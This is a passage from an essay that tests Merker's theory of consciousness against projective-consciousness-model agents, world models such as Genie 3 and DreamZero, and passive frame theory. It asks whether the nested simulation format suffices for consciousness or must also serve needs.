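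Extra inputs alone would not produce this behaviour. DreamZero learned by copying people who steered the robot through tasks, and they probably gave it few examples of leaving a half-cleared table to recharge. The robot would need more such examples, or practice with rewards that score cleared plates and battery charge on the same scale, as the points for GameNGen's first agent did for health and kills. It could practise in a world model like Dreamer 4's, so that a real robot's battery wouldn't have to run out hundreds of times.

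## Virtual agents that choose within a projective inner space

The projective consciousness model is the closest work to the formal model that Merker lacked. David Rudrauf devised it, mainly with Kenneth Williford and Daniel Bennequin, and they have published on it since 2017. It gives an agent an inner space arranged in perspective around a viewpoint, and the agent chooses its moves by calculating how each would change that space. The programs that implement it are tiny compared with Genie or DreamZero, but their equations show how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the layout of its inner space.

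### A space with a horizon

In Euclidean geometry, an object keeps its size wherever it is, and parallel lines never meet. Projective geometry describes how things look from a particular viewpoint, so nearer objects look larger and railway tracks seem to converge on the horizon. The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* says that Renaissance architects and painters began projective geometry and that virtual-reality designers now rely on it. *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness and its role in the control* (2020) explains that projective geometry adds points at infinity to ordinary space, where parallel lines meet.

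Williford, Bennequin and colleagues (2018), in *The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood*, argue that the space we experience must be projective, since Euclidean space has no horizon and no privileged point to look from. They think this holds for imagination as well as sight. If you imagine an object behind you moving away, it seems to get smaller.

The model converts an object's position relative to the agent into a position in the inner space. If the object is x metres to the right, y metres up and z metres ahead, its inner position is

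x ÷ (γz + 1), y ÷ (γz + 1), z ÷ (γz + 1)

The number γ sets the strength of the perspective, and at zero the space is Euclidean. Suppose γ is 1 and a post stands at eye level, 1 metre to the right and 4 metres ahead. The agent then takes a step of 1 metre forward:

| Moment | Position relative to the agent | Position in the inner space |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 m right, 4 m ahead | 0.20 right, 0.80 ahead |
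| After the step | 1 m right, 3 m ahead | 0.25 right, 0.75 ahead |

The post is still 1 metre to the side, but in the inner space its sideways distance has grown by a quarter. Anything the same distance ahead grows in width by the same proportion. A post 99 metres ahead would be at 0.01 right and 0.99 ahead. However far away something is, its distance ahead in the inner space never exceeds 1. That limit is the horizon, where two rails that run straight ahead on either side of the agent meet.

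Williford and colleagues also use the geometry to explain why we never find our own viewpoint among the things we experience. Mathematicians can define a three-dimensional projective space using lines through a point in four dimensions, and that point lies outside the projective space. Its absence from the space resembles Merker's blank at the egocenter, but the agent's own position is a different point, which the formula places at (0, 0, 0), inside the space, where an object could also be.

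Rudrauf's group tested the geometry on the Moon illusion, in which the Moon looks bigger near the horizon than high in the sky. People in virtual reality adjusted a moon near the horizon until it seemed as big as another one higher up. The higher moons looked smaller when the landscape was visible, but not when the researchers removed it. Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2023) report in *The Projective Consciousness Model* that the model predicted how apparent size changed with height better than a straight line did. This is some evidence that projective geometry describes how space looks to us. Other experiments have given less tidy results, and some suggest that visual space departs from simple linear perspective.

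### How an agent weighs what it wants

The model takes its decision rule from active inference, a theory in which an agent works out what is causing its sensations and then plans its actions. The agent tries to minimize free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between what it expects and what it gets. *Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans to assess ToM capacity* (2021) explains that preferences enter the same calculation because the theory encodes them as expectations. An agent that likes being near a cube "expects" to be near it and acts to make that true.

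The inner space links these preferences to movement. An agent should approach things it wants, which makes them take up more of the inner space, and move away from things it dislikes, which makes them take up less. Rudrauf and colleagues report that a thing's effect on the agent is roughly inversely proportional to its distance, so doubling the distance about halves the effect. They add that people's reported fear of threatening things falls with distance in a similar way.

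As a simplified example, suppose each thing adds to the value of a position the agent's liking for that thing divided by its distance in metres. A robot likes a cube (1) and dislikes a rival robot (−2). If it expects the rival to go to the cube, standing 1 metre from both is worth 1 − 2 = −1, while staying 4 metres from both is worth 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so it should keep away. If it expects the rival to end up 4 metres from the cube, standing 1 metre from the cube and 4 metres from the rival is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it should approach the cube.

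Rudrauf's group staged much the same dilemma with two small toy robots and two cubes. Both robots liked the same cube, and one robot disliked the other. Partway through, the researchers swapped the cubes. When both robots had seen the swap, the robot that disliked its rival predicted that the rival would go to the cube they both liked, and moved away. In the other condition, the researchers turned the rival round so that it missed the swap. The first robot then simulated its rival's inner space, predicted that the rival would go to the wrong place, and approached the cube itself.

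A simulation with virtual people involved more guessing about each other. Two characters each chose between a better and a worse vending machine, and could not see each other on the way. The first disliked the second and wrongly assumed that the dislike was mutual. It expected the second to go to the better machine, so it went to the worse one. But the second liked company, predicted this choice and went there too. After seeing the second's friendly reaction, the first revised its beliefs. On the second trial, it correctly expected the other character to look for it at the worse machine, so it went to the better one and was alone there.

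Williford and colleagues describe a third simulation, in which an agent starts in a safe but dull room. A pleasant room lies beyond an unpleasant one with a pit in it. Agents that were more likely to imagine distant places hesitated at the pit, then crossed it and reached the pleasant room. Those that seldom did so wandered near their starting point.

In one respect these agents are closer to Merker's selection triangle than Dreamer 4 or DreamZero are, because their likes and dislikes compete while they act, and distance affects the outcome. But the researchers set the preferences as numbers. Although another agent's influence can change them, nothing in the simulations resembles a thirst that grows until the agent drinks. Every agent also has a projective inner space, so the simulations cannot show whether the geometry makes a difference.

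### Curiosity in two geometries

Sergeant-Perthuis, Ruet and colleagues (2025), in *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent's internal space*, tested this directly. They built two agents that differed only in their inner space, which was Euclidean in one and projective in the other. Neither agent had likes or dislikes, only curiosity about where an object was.

An agent's belief about the object is a probability distribution over its inner space, and its sensor is slightly blurred. For each possible move, the agent calculates how the move would shift and stretch the distribution, then how much information it could expect to gain from its next observation, which is called the move's epistemic value. It makes the move with the highest epistemic value, observes the object, updates the distribution and starts again.

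The post can show why geometry matters here. Suppose the agent is unsure of the post's sideways position by about half a metre. From 4 metres away, that is a spread of 0.1 in the projective space. Let the sensor's blur also be 0.1. For a simple bell-shaped cloud in one dimension, the expected information in bits is

½ log₂(1 + spread² ÷ blur²)

where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The Euclidean agent starts with the same spread and blur in its own inner space:

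| Agent | Spread of the belief | Blur of the sensor | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projective, staying 4 m away | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.50 bits |
| Projective, stepping to 3 m | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.68 bits |
| Euclidean, staying or stepping | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.50 bits |

As the projective agent approaches the object, its inner space magnifies its uncertainty about the object's position but not its sensor's blur, so it can learn more from closer up. In a Euclidean inner space, a step shifts this uncertainty without stretching it, so the agent can learn the same amount from every position. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved both results for a simple sensor, assuming that the projective agent always faces the object.

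The researchers then simulated the agents on a flat floor, with an object 2 units away. At each of 20 steps, an agent could stay put or move in one of eight directions. The projective agent always approached the object. The Euclidean agent never moved, because all its options had the same value and the researchers had programmed it to stay put in a tie. A different rule for ties could have made it wander at random.

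Another simulation had two objects. The agent could turn as well as move, but its field of view was so narrow that it could observe only one object at a time. Each observation left less to learn about that object, which made the other more attractive. Projective agents approached one object and then switched to the other. They switched less often when the perspective was strong, because getting closer to an object increased the value of continuing towards it, and more often when the sensor was sharp, because they learned quickly. Some switched so often that they turned away before reaching the object.

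The Euclidean agent still did not approach either object, but it turned back and forth between them more than any other agent did. This matters for Merker's theory because he treats turning the gaze as the main output of his system. The agent had no perspective in its inner space, but it still chose where to look based on what it did not yet know. In this experiment, the projective layout was necessary for approaching objects but not for selecting targets.

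Even the projective agent's approach depended on an assumption about its sensor. The blur has a fixed size in the inner space, but its size in metres changes with distance. In the example, a sideways blur of 0.1 amounts to 50 centimetres at a distance of 4 metres and 40 centimetres at 3 metres. A Euclidean agent whose sensor got worse with distance in exactly this way would expect the same information from each position, because changing the coordinates neither adds nor removes information, and so it would have the same reason to approach.

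The layout of an inner space can change what an agent does, but only in combination with the sensor and a rule for choosing moves. Without that rule, the same space would not make an agent approach anything. The projective layout builds in the useful fact that things are clearer from close up, but a designer could supply that fact in another way. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues say they would like to try more realistic sensors.

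### What these agents have of Merker's format

The agents have a world arranged around a viewpoint, but the basic model leaves out the body. Rudrauf and colleagues treat a step forward as a change in the whole inner space, so the agent does not need to represent its own position. They regard such a representation as a later extension. In Merker's nested format, by contrast, a simulated body moves through a world that stays still. The agents in the two-object simulation also lack a single space containing both objects. To simplify the calculation, the researchers gave each agent a separate inner view of each object, as if it were facing both.

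Williford and colleagues' projective model includes a stable part, a mostly unconscious world model stored in memory, in which a building keeps the same shape from every side. The conscious space is a changing perspective on this world model. Merker places stability in experience itself, where the room seems to stay still as we look around. The two accounts may be compatible, since a building can seem to loom as we approach without seeming to grow.

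They differ more clearly about planning. *The Projective Wave Theory of Consciousness* (2024), which sets out a different theory, explains that the projective model transforms the inner space to anticipate the effects of actions, whereas Merker's basic simulation represents only the present. They also differ about anatomy, since Rudrauf and colleagues tentatively place the machinery for projective geometry mainly towards the back of the cortex, not in the midbrain. When the 2024 paper appeared, nobody had implemented the projective model's account of what neurons do.

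### What consciousness requires, and a small program that has it

Despite these differences, Merker joined Williford and Rudrauf in criticizing the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with integrated information, measured by a quantity called phi. In *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021), the three argue that phi really measures how effectively a network with specialized parts passes information throughout itself. Electrical power grids, social networks and some circuit boards also do this, so the theory has to count them as conscious, which they take as evidence against it. They think projective geometry comes closer to capturing the spatial side of experience. Williford and Rudrauf had already set out a fuller list of requirements with two other colleagues. According to that list, a world appears to an organism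 in a three-dimensional space around a viewpoint. Experience combines the senses, joins the present to the moments just before and after it, and includes a basic awareness of itself. Its function is to help an organism with competing preferences control its body, which is close to the function Merker proposed.

A critic who faults Tononi's theory for implying that a circuit board is conscious can raise the same objection to the projective model about toy robots. Rudrauf and colleagues offer a working definition of consciousness on which a certain kind of mathematical model can describe conscious agents. The modelled agent is uncertain about its surroundings, takes account of what other agents may do, and has an inner space that projective transformations act on. The program behind the toy robots nearly fits this description, and a programmer could write a smaller one with one object and one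 rival.

One reply is that the definition specifies how to model conscious agents without implying that everything that fits the model is conscious. The longer list is also slightly harder to satisfy, though a programmer could easily add a second sense and a memory of the last few seconds. Self-awareness is the main obstacle, but requiring a program to be aware of itself before it counts as conscious presupposes part of what the theory is supposed to explain. Rudrauf and colleagues speculate that this awareness comes from a symmetry in projective geometry between observing and being observed, but they leave the mathematics to future work.

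They aim to describe the structure and functions of experience in a form that experiments can test, and they say they are not trying to explain how its geometry comes into existence. Williford and colleagues call the model metaphysically neutral, though they think it fits well with a computational view of the mind and might run on non-biological hardware. In *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, a reply to their critics, Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2022) treat as outliers both the claim that consciousness is an intractable problem and the claim that somebody has already solved it. This position allows them to deny that the toy robots experience anything. But if the robots use the geometry to choose and still experience nothing, then a person must have something more than a projective space in use.

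## Whether Merker's theory requires the format alone or also its use

The nine cases below have different parts of what Merker describes. Eight are familiar, including the robot DreamZero and the projective agents with likes and dislikes. The ninth is the lamprey, a jawless fish whose tectum combines several senses. In his reply to the 2007 commentaries, Merker wrote that the real question of his article was whether a lamprey might be conscious. The last column shows whether a system's model affects what that system itself does, and question marks indicate uncertain entries.

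| Case | Nested format | Model of actual circumstances | Needs | Three-way interface | Influence on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamprey | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes? |
| Box jellyfish | No | No | Yes? | No | No model to use |
| Rat without a cortex | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes? |
| Insect | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
| Genie 3 | ? | No | No | No | No |
| GameNGen | No? | No | No | No | No |
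| Dreamer 4 | ? | Yes, of the game | No, a task | No? | Yes |
| DreamZero | ? | Yes | No, an instruction | In part? | Yes |
| Projective agent | In part, no separate body | Yes | In part, fixed likes | Yes? | Yes |

The format column of the table has the fewest firm answers. The jellyfish clearly lacks the format, but nobody has established that any of the other systems has all of it. Genie 3 matters most here because it might have the format but has none of the other features in the table. If researchers found the format in it, they would have to decide whether Merker's theory implies that it is conscious.

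Dreamer 4 and DreamZero use their models for tasks people gave them. When Merker writes about the use of the simulation, he means that it helps an animal meet its own needs.

### What Merker wrote

The 2007 article describes a simulation made of neurons. Merker's reply, printed with it, contains two broader statements about what makes such a simulation conscious.

Near the beginning, Merker says the key to his proposal is that an arrangement that nests a map of the body within a map of the world, around the origin of shared coordinates, is "conscious by virtue of that very arrangement itself", however simple its contents. His reason is that it puts a subject "in the presence of something other than itself". For example, we see a lamp post from where we are, but it does not see us. Merker treats this one-way relation as the main sign of consciousness.

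At the end of the reply, Merker extends the claim to machines. He has a hunch that any creature or device that got around in the world as efficiently as a vertebrate, with no more neurons or silicon, would need this kind of simulation and would therefore be conscious. Whether it is conscious depends, he writes, on "the format, and not the medium of its implementation".

Taken alone, these statements suggest that the format is enough, but Merker pairs each with a remark about use. In the first passage, he adds that the body map, the world map and the origin work together to make orienting economical "for the fulfillment of needs". He also defines the subject as an egocenter "under the influence of motivational bias". In the second, he describes the simulated body and world as devices for controlling action efficiently, again to fulfil needs.

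These remarks could be part of his description of what is conscious, or they could explain why brains have such a thing. The phrase about the medium doesn't settle which, because it contrasts the format with the material it is made of. It implies that silicon could replace neurons, but not that a simulation could do without needs.

The hunch about machines doesn't apply to Genie 3 either, since Genie 3 doesn't move around in the world. DreamZero does, but given its hardware and its failures at unfamiliar tasks, it is nowhere near as efficient as a vertebrate.

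Other passages in the article and reply support different answers. Merker lists being "subject to motivational bias" among the interface's "essential attributes" of phenomenal consciousness, alongside the nesting of body in world. This favours including needs. But he also counts the lowest step of his scale of sentience, the bare registering of "This", as conscious, and being affected by something comes only at the third step. In his reply, though, he puts emotions of different kinds and strengths at the second step, so even this simple form of consciousness may involve something like needs.

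In the 2013 paper, Merker proposes that the first-person perspective originates in the requirements of action control. This leaves open whether his theory requires the format alone or also its use, because something that originates in a requirement can continue to exist when it no longer meets that requirement.

### Two arguments about what a subject is

If the format is enough, Merker's argument goes like this:

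1. An arrangement is conscious if it puts a subject in the presence of something other than itself.
2. A subject is the origin from which a nested simulation locates its body and its world.
3. A simulation can have such an origin without having needs or affecting any action.
4. It makes no difference whether the simulation runs on neurons or silicon.
5. So a simulator with the nested format is conscious even if it chooses no actions.

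If use is necessary too, the argument changes in the middle:

1. An arrangement is conscious if it puts a subject in the presence of something other than itself.
2. A subject is the origin of a nested simulation when needs influence what the system selects from there.
3. Needs can have this influence only in a system that has needs and selects something.
4. It makes no difference whether the simulation runs on neurons or silicon.
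5. So the nested format does not by itself make a simulator conscious.

The two arguments differ on what a subject is. The argument that includes use does not rule out that Genie 3 is conscious for some other reason. But Merker also writes that the format "defines consciousness". If he means this literally, and being biased by needs is part of the format, then a simulator without needs is not conscious.

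### The format in an ordinary video game

An ordinary first-person video game is a harder test for the format than Genie 3, because its programmers know exactly what it represents. The engine stores the position of every wall and lamp post, whether or not the player can see it. It also stores the character's position and, in many games, joint angles. When the character turns, the engine changes the character's direction and leaves the walls where they are. To draw the picture, it recalculates all these positions relative to a virtual camera in the character's head.

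Such an engine seems to meet all four requirements of the format. If the format is enough, the game is conscious, and we have better evidence for this than for Genie 3.

Merker could reply that his simulation is analog. He distinguished it from every model made of symbols in his answer to Gardner, and a list of coordinates is not a map. But a programmer could store the same scene as a three-dimensional grid, in which places in the grid stand for places in the world. It would be strange if changing how the scene is stored produced experience. If the map instead has to be physically laid out in the hardware, as maps are in the colliculus, Genie 3 would probably fail as well, because a computer's memory doesn't have to be laid out like the street it represents.

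Someone could accept that these games are conscious, but Merker could not easily do so, because he, Williford and Rudrauf criticized Tononi's theory for a similar implication about circuit boards.

If Merker's theory also requires the format to be used, it excludes the ordinary game, but a programmer could change that with a few lines of code. These could give the character a thirst that rises until it drinks, a hunger that rises until it eats, and a rule that weighs both against the distance to food and water. The character would then choose much as the animal did in the earlier example with food ahead and water behind. The game would have the format, something like needs, and an interface between needs, targets and actions.

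A critic could say that this thirst is only a number and that nothing is worse off when it rises. That may be right, but it adds a new requirement that the system itself have something to lose. Merker comes close to this requirement when he suggests that the selection triangle computes roughly "consequentiality", which covers whatever might matter to an animal, but he does not explain what makes something matter.

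### A stopped heart

Merker argues from evolution that the simulation exists because it helped animals choose. This doesn't by itself show that use is essential, because the function that explains why a trait evolved is not always part of what the trait is.

When surgeons stop a patient's heart during an operation, it is still a heart. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of biological functions explains why. She defines a trait's "proper function" as what earlier examples of the trait did that helps explain why organisms kept reproducing it. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's proper function. A stopped heart still has this function because of its history.

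If being conscious, like being a heart, depended on proper function, a simulation in an animal's brain could be conscious even while the animal was not using it, because such simulations helped the animal's ancestors meet their needs. But training shaped Genie 3 to predict video, and its designers built it to provide worlds for other people and agents to act in. Such a theory could therefore exclude Genie 3 without requiring an animal to use its simulation at every moment.

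But evolutionary history is a poor guide to whether a system is conscious now. A person's brain has the same evolutionary history before, during and after an absence seizure, yet Merker thinks consciousness stops during the seizure and returns afterward. So something about the brain's present activity must make the difference.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson raises a further problem. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate has no ancestors, so on Millikan's account its organs have no proper functions. Millikan accepts that such a creature would have no beliefs or intentions. The claim that it would feel nothing on stubbing its toe is much harder to accept, since its nerves and brain would respond exactly as ours do.

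So if use matters, it is probably present use. Surgeons can keep a donor heart beating outside the body before a transplant, although it is not supplying anybody with blood. If experience is like the beating, running the simulation is enough, but if it is like supplying blood, the simulation has to serve something. Merker calls consciousness a "mode of function", which could describe either, and we cannot tell from his account of why the simulation evolved which comparison is right.

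### Whether an unused map is a map of a body

Another argument for use is that matching something isn't enough to make a map of it. A crack in a wall can have the same outline as the coast of Norway without being a map of Norway. Similarly, if researchers found a group of numbers in Genie 3 that change in step with the posture of a body, the match might be a coincidence.

Millikan argues that what a representation is about depends on what uses it. A honeybee returning to the hive dances at an angle that corresponds to the direction of nectar. Other bees use the angle to choose which way to fly, and they find nectar only if the angle was right. This is why the dance is about the location of nectar rather than, say, how tired the dancer is.

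Genie 3 could pass this test without choosing any actions. Part of the network might use the numbers that represent the body's posture to draw the next frame, and researchers could check this by altering those numbers and seeing whether the frame changes. The argument therefore shows that something has to use the map, but using it to draw frames could be enough.

Merker's definition of the simulation requires more than the format. He calls the simulated body the "action domain" and the simulated world the "target domain". On this definition, a body is what the system can move, and a world is where it finds things to aim at. In a Genie 3 session, a hand may reach for a door because the player wants to open it, but the action and the target are then the player's. Genie 3 has no targets of its own, so even a perfectly accurate simulated street would not be a world in Merker's sense.

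This is better evidence than the evolutionary argument that the theory also requires use, because it concerns what the parts of the simulation are. But it depends on how much the two labels imply. Merker may have meant them only to show which corner of the selection triangle each part supplies.

### A minute without needs

Suppose a device could block all signals about an animal's needs, and only those, for one minute. The device comes on while a thirsty rat is crossing the floor towards a dish of water. The brain still receives information about the floor, the dish and the position of the rat's paws, but none about thirst, fear or pain.

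If the format alone is enough, the rat still sees the dish and feels the floor, but it no longer cares about either. If needs must also be influencing the simulation at that moment, the rat stops having any experience and starts again a minute later.

With the device on, a rat's brain would have no information about thirst at all. A rat that has just drunk and eaten is different because its low thirst still affects its choices by making water less attractive than something else.

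Five macaques with damage to the roof of the midbrain came about as close to this as real cases do. Merker describes a 1962 lecture in which the neurologist Derek Denny-Brown reported on them. The monkeys made no sounds, responded much less to their surroundings and spent long periods "staring aimlessly into space". Their symptoms varied, and Merker suspects that the worst came from damage to the periaqueductal gray underneath, which is part of his system for needs. Monkeys that saw everything but wanted nothing might behave this way, but so might monkeys that were awake and had no experience. The damage was also permanent and affected more than signals about needs.

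A robot could have a model in the nested format and a circuit through which a low battery influences its choices. If somebody switched the circuit off, the model would for a moment go through exactly the same states as it would have with the circuit on, because the battery level affected only what the robot did, not how the model represented the room. If experience requires active needs, any experience of the room would end as soon as the circuit was switched off, even though the robot's representation of the room had not changed.

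Someone who thinks use is essential can answer that the whole interface is conscious, not the model alone, and that switching off the needs removes part of the interface. This fits Merker's statement that the interface has the attributes of consciousness. But it oddly implies that whether the robot sees a room can depend on a connection that has no effect on how the room looks to it.

Merker's theory could avoid this result by requiring only that the simulation belong to a system in which needs can influence choices, even if something temporarily blocks that influence. The rat would then remain conscious for the minute because the connections are still there. But it is hard to say why Genie 3 wouldn't also qualify, since an engineer could connect it to a robot's battery tomorrow. Unblocking an existing connection seems different from building a new one, but the difference is small if a machine's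 connection can be made by flipping a switch inside it. Millikan's appeal to history could separate the rat from Genie 3, since only the rat's simulation has the proper function of serving needs, but then the duplicate from the swamp would have no experience.

Merker's wording slightly favours requiring needs as well as the format, mainly because he defines the subject as having needs. His reasoning does not favour this, because he argues from the one-way relation between a viewpoint and what lies around it, and a simulation without needs could have that relation too. He never had to choose between requiring the format alone and requiring needs as well, because animals have both.

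### A conscious field that chooses nothing

Ezequiel Morsella, one of the commentators on the 2007 article, later developed passive frame theory, in which consciousness is necessary for choosing actions but does not choose them. *A New Motor Approach to Consciousness* (Graziano and Morsella, 2020) summarizes the theory. In this theory, the conscious field is everything a person is aware of at one moment, including sights, urges and memories. Some unconscious mechanisms produce these contents, and others respond to them by selecting an action. The field has no memory or reasoning of its own and only lets all its contents influence the selection together.

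A swimmer underwater has an urge to breathe in but also knows they are surrounded by water. Because the urge and the knowledge are both in the conscious field, the swimmer holds their breath. Without the field, skilled actions can still occur, but they don't suit the situation. In anarchic hand syndrome, a neurological condition, a person's hand may undo a button for no reason. Graziano and Morsella compare the conscious field to a car window, which does nothing itself but is essential to the driver.

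According to Merker's theory, Genie 3's failure to choose actions doesn't count against its being conscious, since the conscious field doesn't choose them either. But the field has to influence something that does. In people, the field influences the system that controls the skeletal muscles, and it contains competing urges as well as a scene. Genie 3 has no urges and no system of its own that uses the scene to select an action, so it could still fail to meet the theory's requirements.

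The player of Genie 3 might seem to be the driver. The picture on the screen influences which key the player presses, and the keypress changes the picture. In Merker's later account of the brain, the pulvinar holds the scene while the colliculus selects the next glance. One could argue that the player's role is roughly that of the colliculus, and Genie 3's that of the pulvinar.

The comparison fails because the parts are connected differently. In Merker's brain, needs, targets and the body's position affect one another within one system. The player's thirst never reaches Genie 3, which receives only a command such as "turn left". The player also has to look at the screen and build a model of the street in their own brain, and they use this model, rather than Genie 3's, to decide what to do. In the player's model, their body is sitting on a chair in front of a flat screen that shows the street.

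This reply works less well for an artificial agent. While Dreamer 4 practises, its policy chooses actions from the world model's internal activity, with no screen between them. The world model and the policy are then parts of one system, and the world model could be something like a conscious field for the policy, though Dreamer 4 would still lack competing urges.

Passive frame theory is about people, and extending it to machines takes further argument. Heredia Cedillo, Lambert and Morsella (2024), in *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures*, propose three steps for extending it to other creatures: define the kind of consciousness being looked for, find out how conscious and unconscious processes differ in the human brain, and ask how far those differences generalize. They also point out that evolution can be haphazard. Human brains may therefore use consciousness to combine many influences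 on action only because evolution happened upon that solution, and an engineer might combine the same influences without it.

### If consciousness has no role in controlling action

Merker and Morsella both assume that consciousness helps us act. Hommel (2013), in *Dancing in the dark*, argues that nobody has shown this. People can correct a movement in response to something they never consciously saw. When experimenters flash a cue and hide it with another image, people don't notice the cue, but it can still prepare them for a particular task or make them stop an action they had planned. By the estimates Hommel cites, a conscious experience takes at least 300 to 500 milliseconds to develop, which is too slow for many everyday actions.

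People control some actions better when they are conscious of the relevant information, but Hommel thinks there may be a simpler explanation. Suppose people follow a faint arrow correctly 90 percent of the time when they notice it and 60 percent of the time when they don't. Noticing the arrow may not have helped them, because the brain's response to the same arrow varies from one occasion to the next, and a strong response could both make people notice the arrow and guide their hands better. To show that consciousness helps, an experimenter would have to remove awareness of the arrow without weakening the brain's response to it, and Hommel knew of no experiment that had done so.

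If Hommel is right, Genie 3's lack of control over actions doesn't show that it has no experience, because experience doesn't control our actions either. But this wouldn't strengthen the case that Genie 3 has experience. Merker connects consciousness with the nested format because the format helps an animal decide what to do. If consciousness plays no part in that decision, the format's usefulness is no longer evidence that the format produces experience.

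Hommel suggests that consciousness may instead have social uses, because we can tell other people what we are conscious of. We can explain our plans, give instructions and discuss what went wrong, and other people's reactions influence what we do later. Genie 3 cannot report on its internal states. A language model can discuss plans fluently, but that is weak evidence of experience, since it learned from people describing their own experiences.

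The timing is a problem for the 2007 version of Merker's theory. People often move their eyes again within a few hundred milliseconds, so a conscious scene that took 300 to 500 milliseconds to develop would often arrive too late to influence the next glance. This is less of a problem for the 2013 version, which places the choice of glances outside the conscious scene. Slower decisions are not a problem for either version. For example, someone climbing out of a pit full of carbon dioxide has several seconds in which the feeling of suffocation could influence where they go.

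Hommel's evidence is also only weakly relevant to choices between competing needs. Hommel objects that the few effects that seem to require consciousness come from sessions of tens or hundreds of repetitive trials, unlike ordinary voluntary action. The experiments with hidden cues are similarly artificial. Pressing a button after an unseen cue doesn't require weighing thirst against hunger when water is in one place and food in another. Merker claims only that consciousness makes such choices more efficient. Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Control over Action*, also accepts that unconscious processes contribute a great deal to action but considers the challenges to conscious control overblown.

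An experiment could test Merker's claim by Hommel's standard. Hungry and thirsty volunteers would walk through a virtual building with food and water in different rooms and cues on the walls showing where each was. The experimenters would make people unaware of some cues while keeping the brain's response to them equally strong. If people still got what they needed but walked further than when they were aware of the cues, consciousness would seem to provide the saving that Merker predicts. If they walked no further, the result would cast serious doubt on his account of what consciousness is for and on his main reason for expecting experience wherever the nested format occurs.
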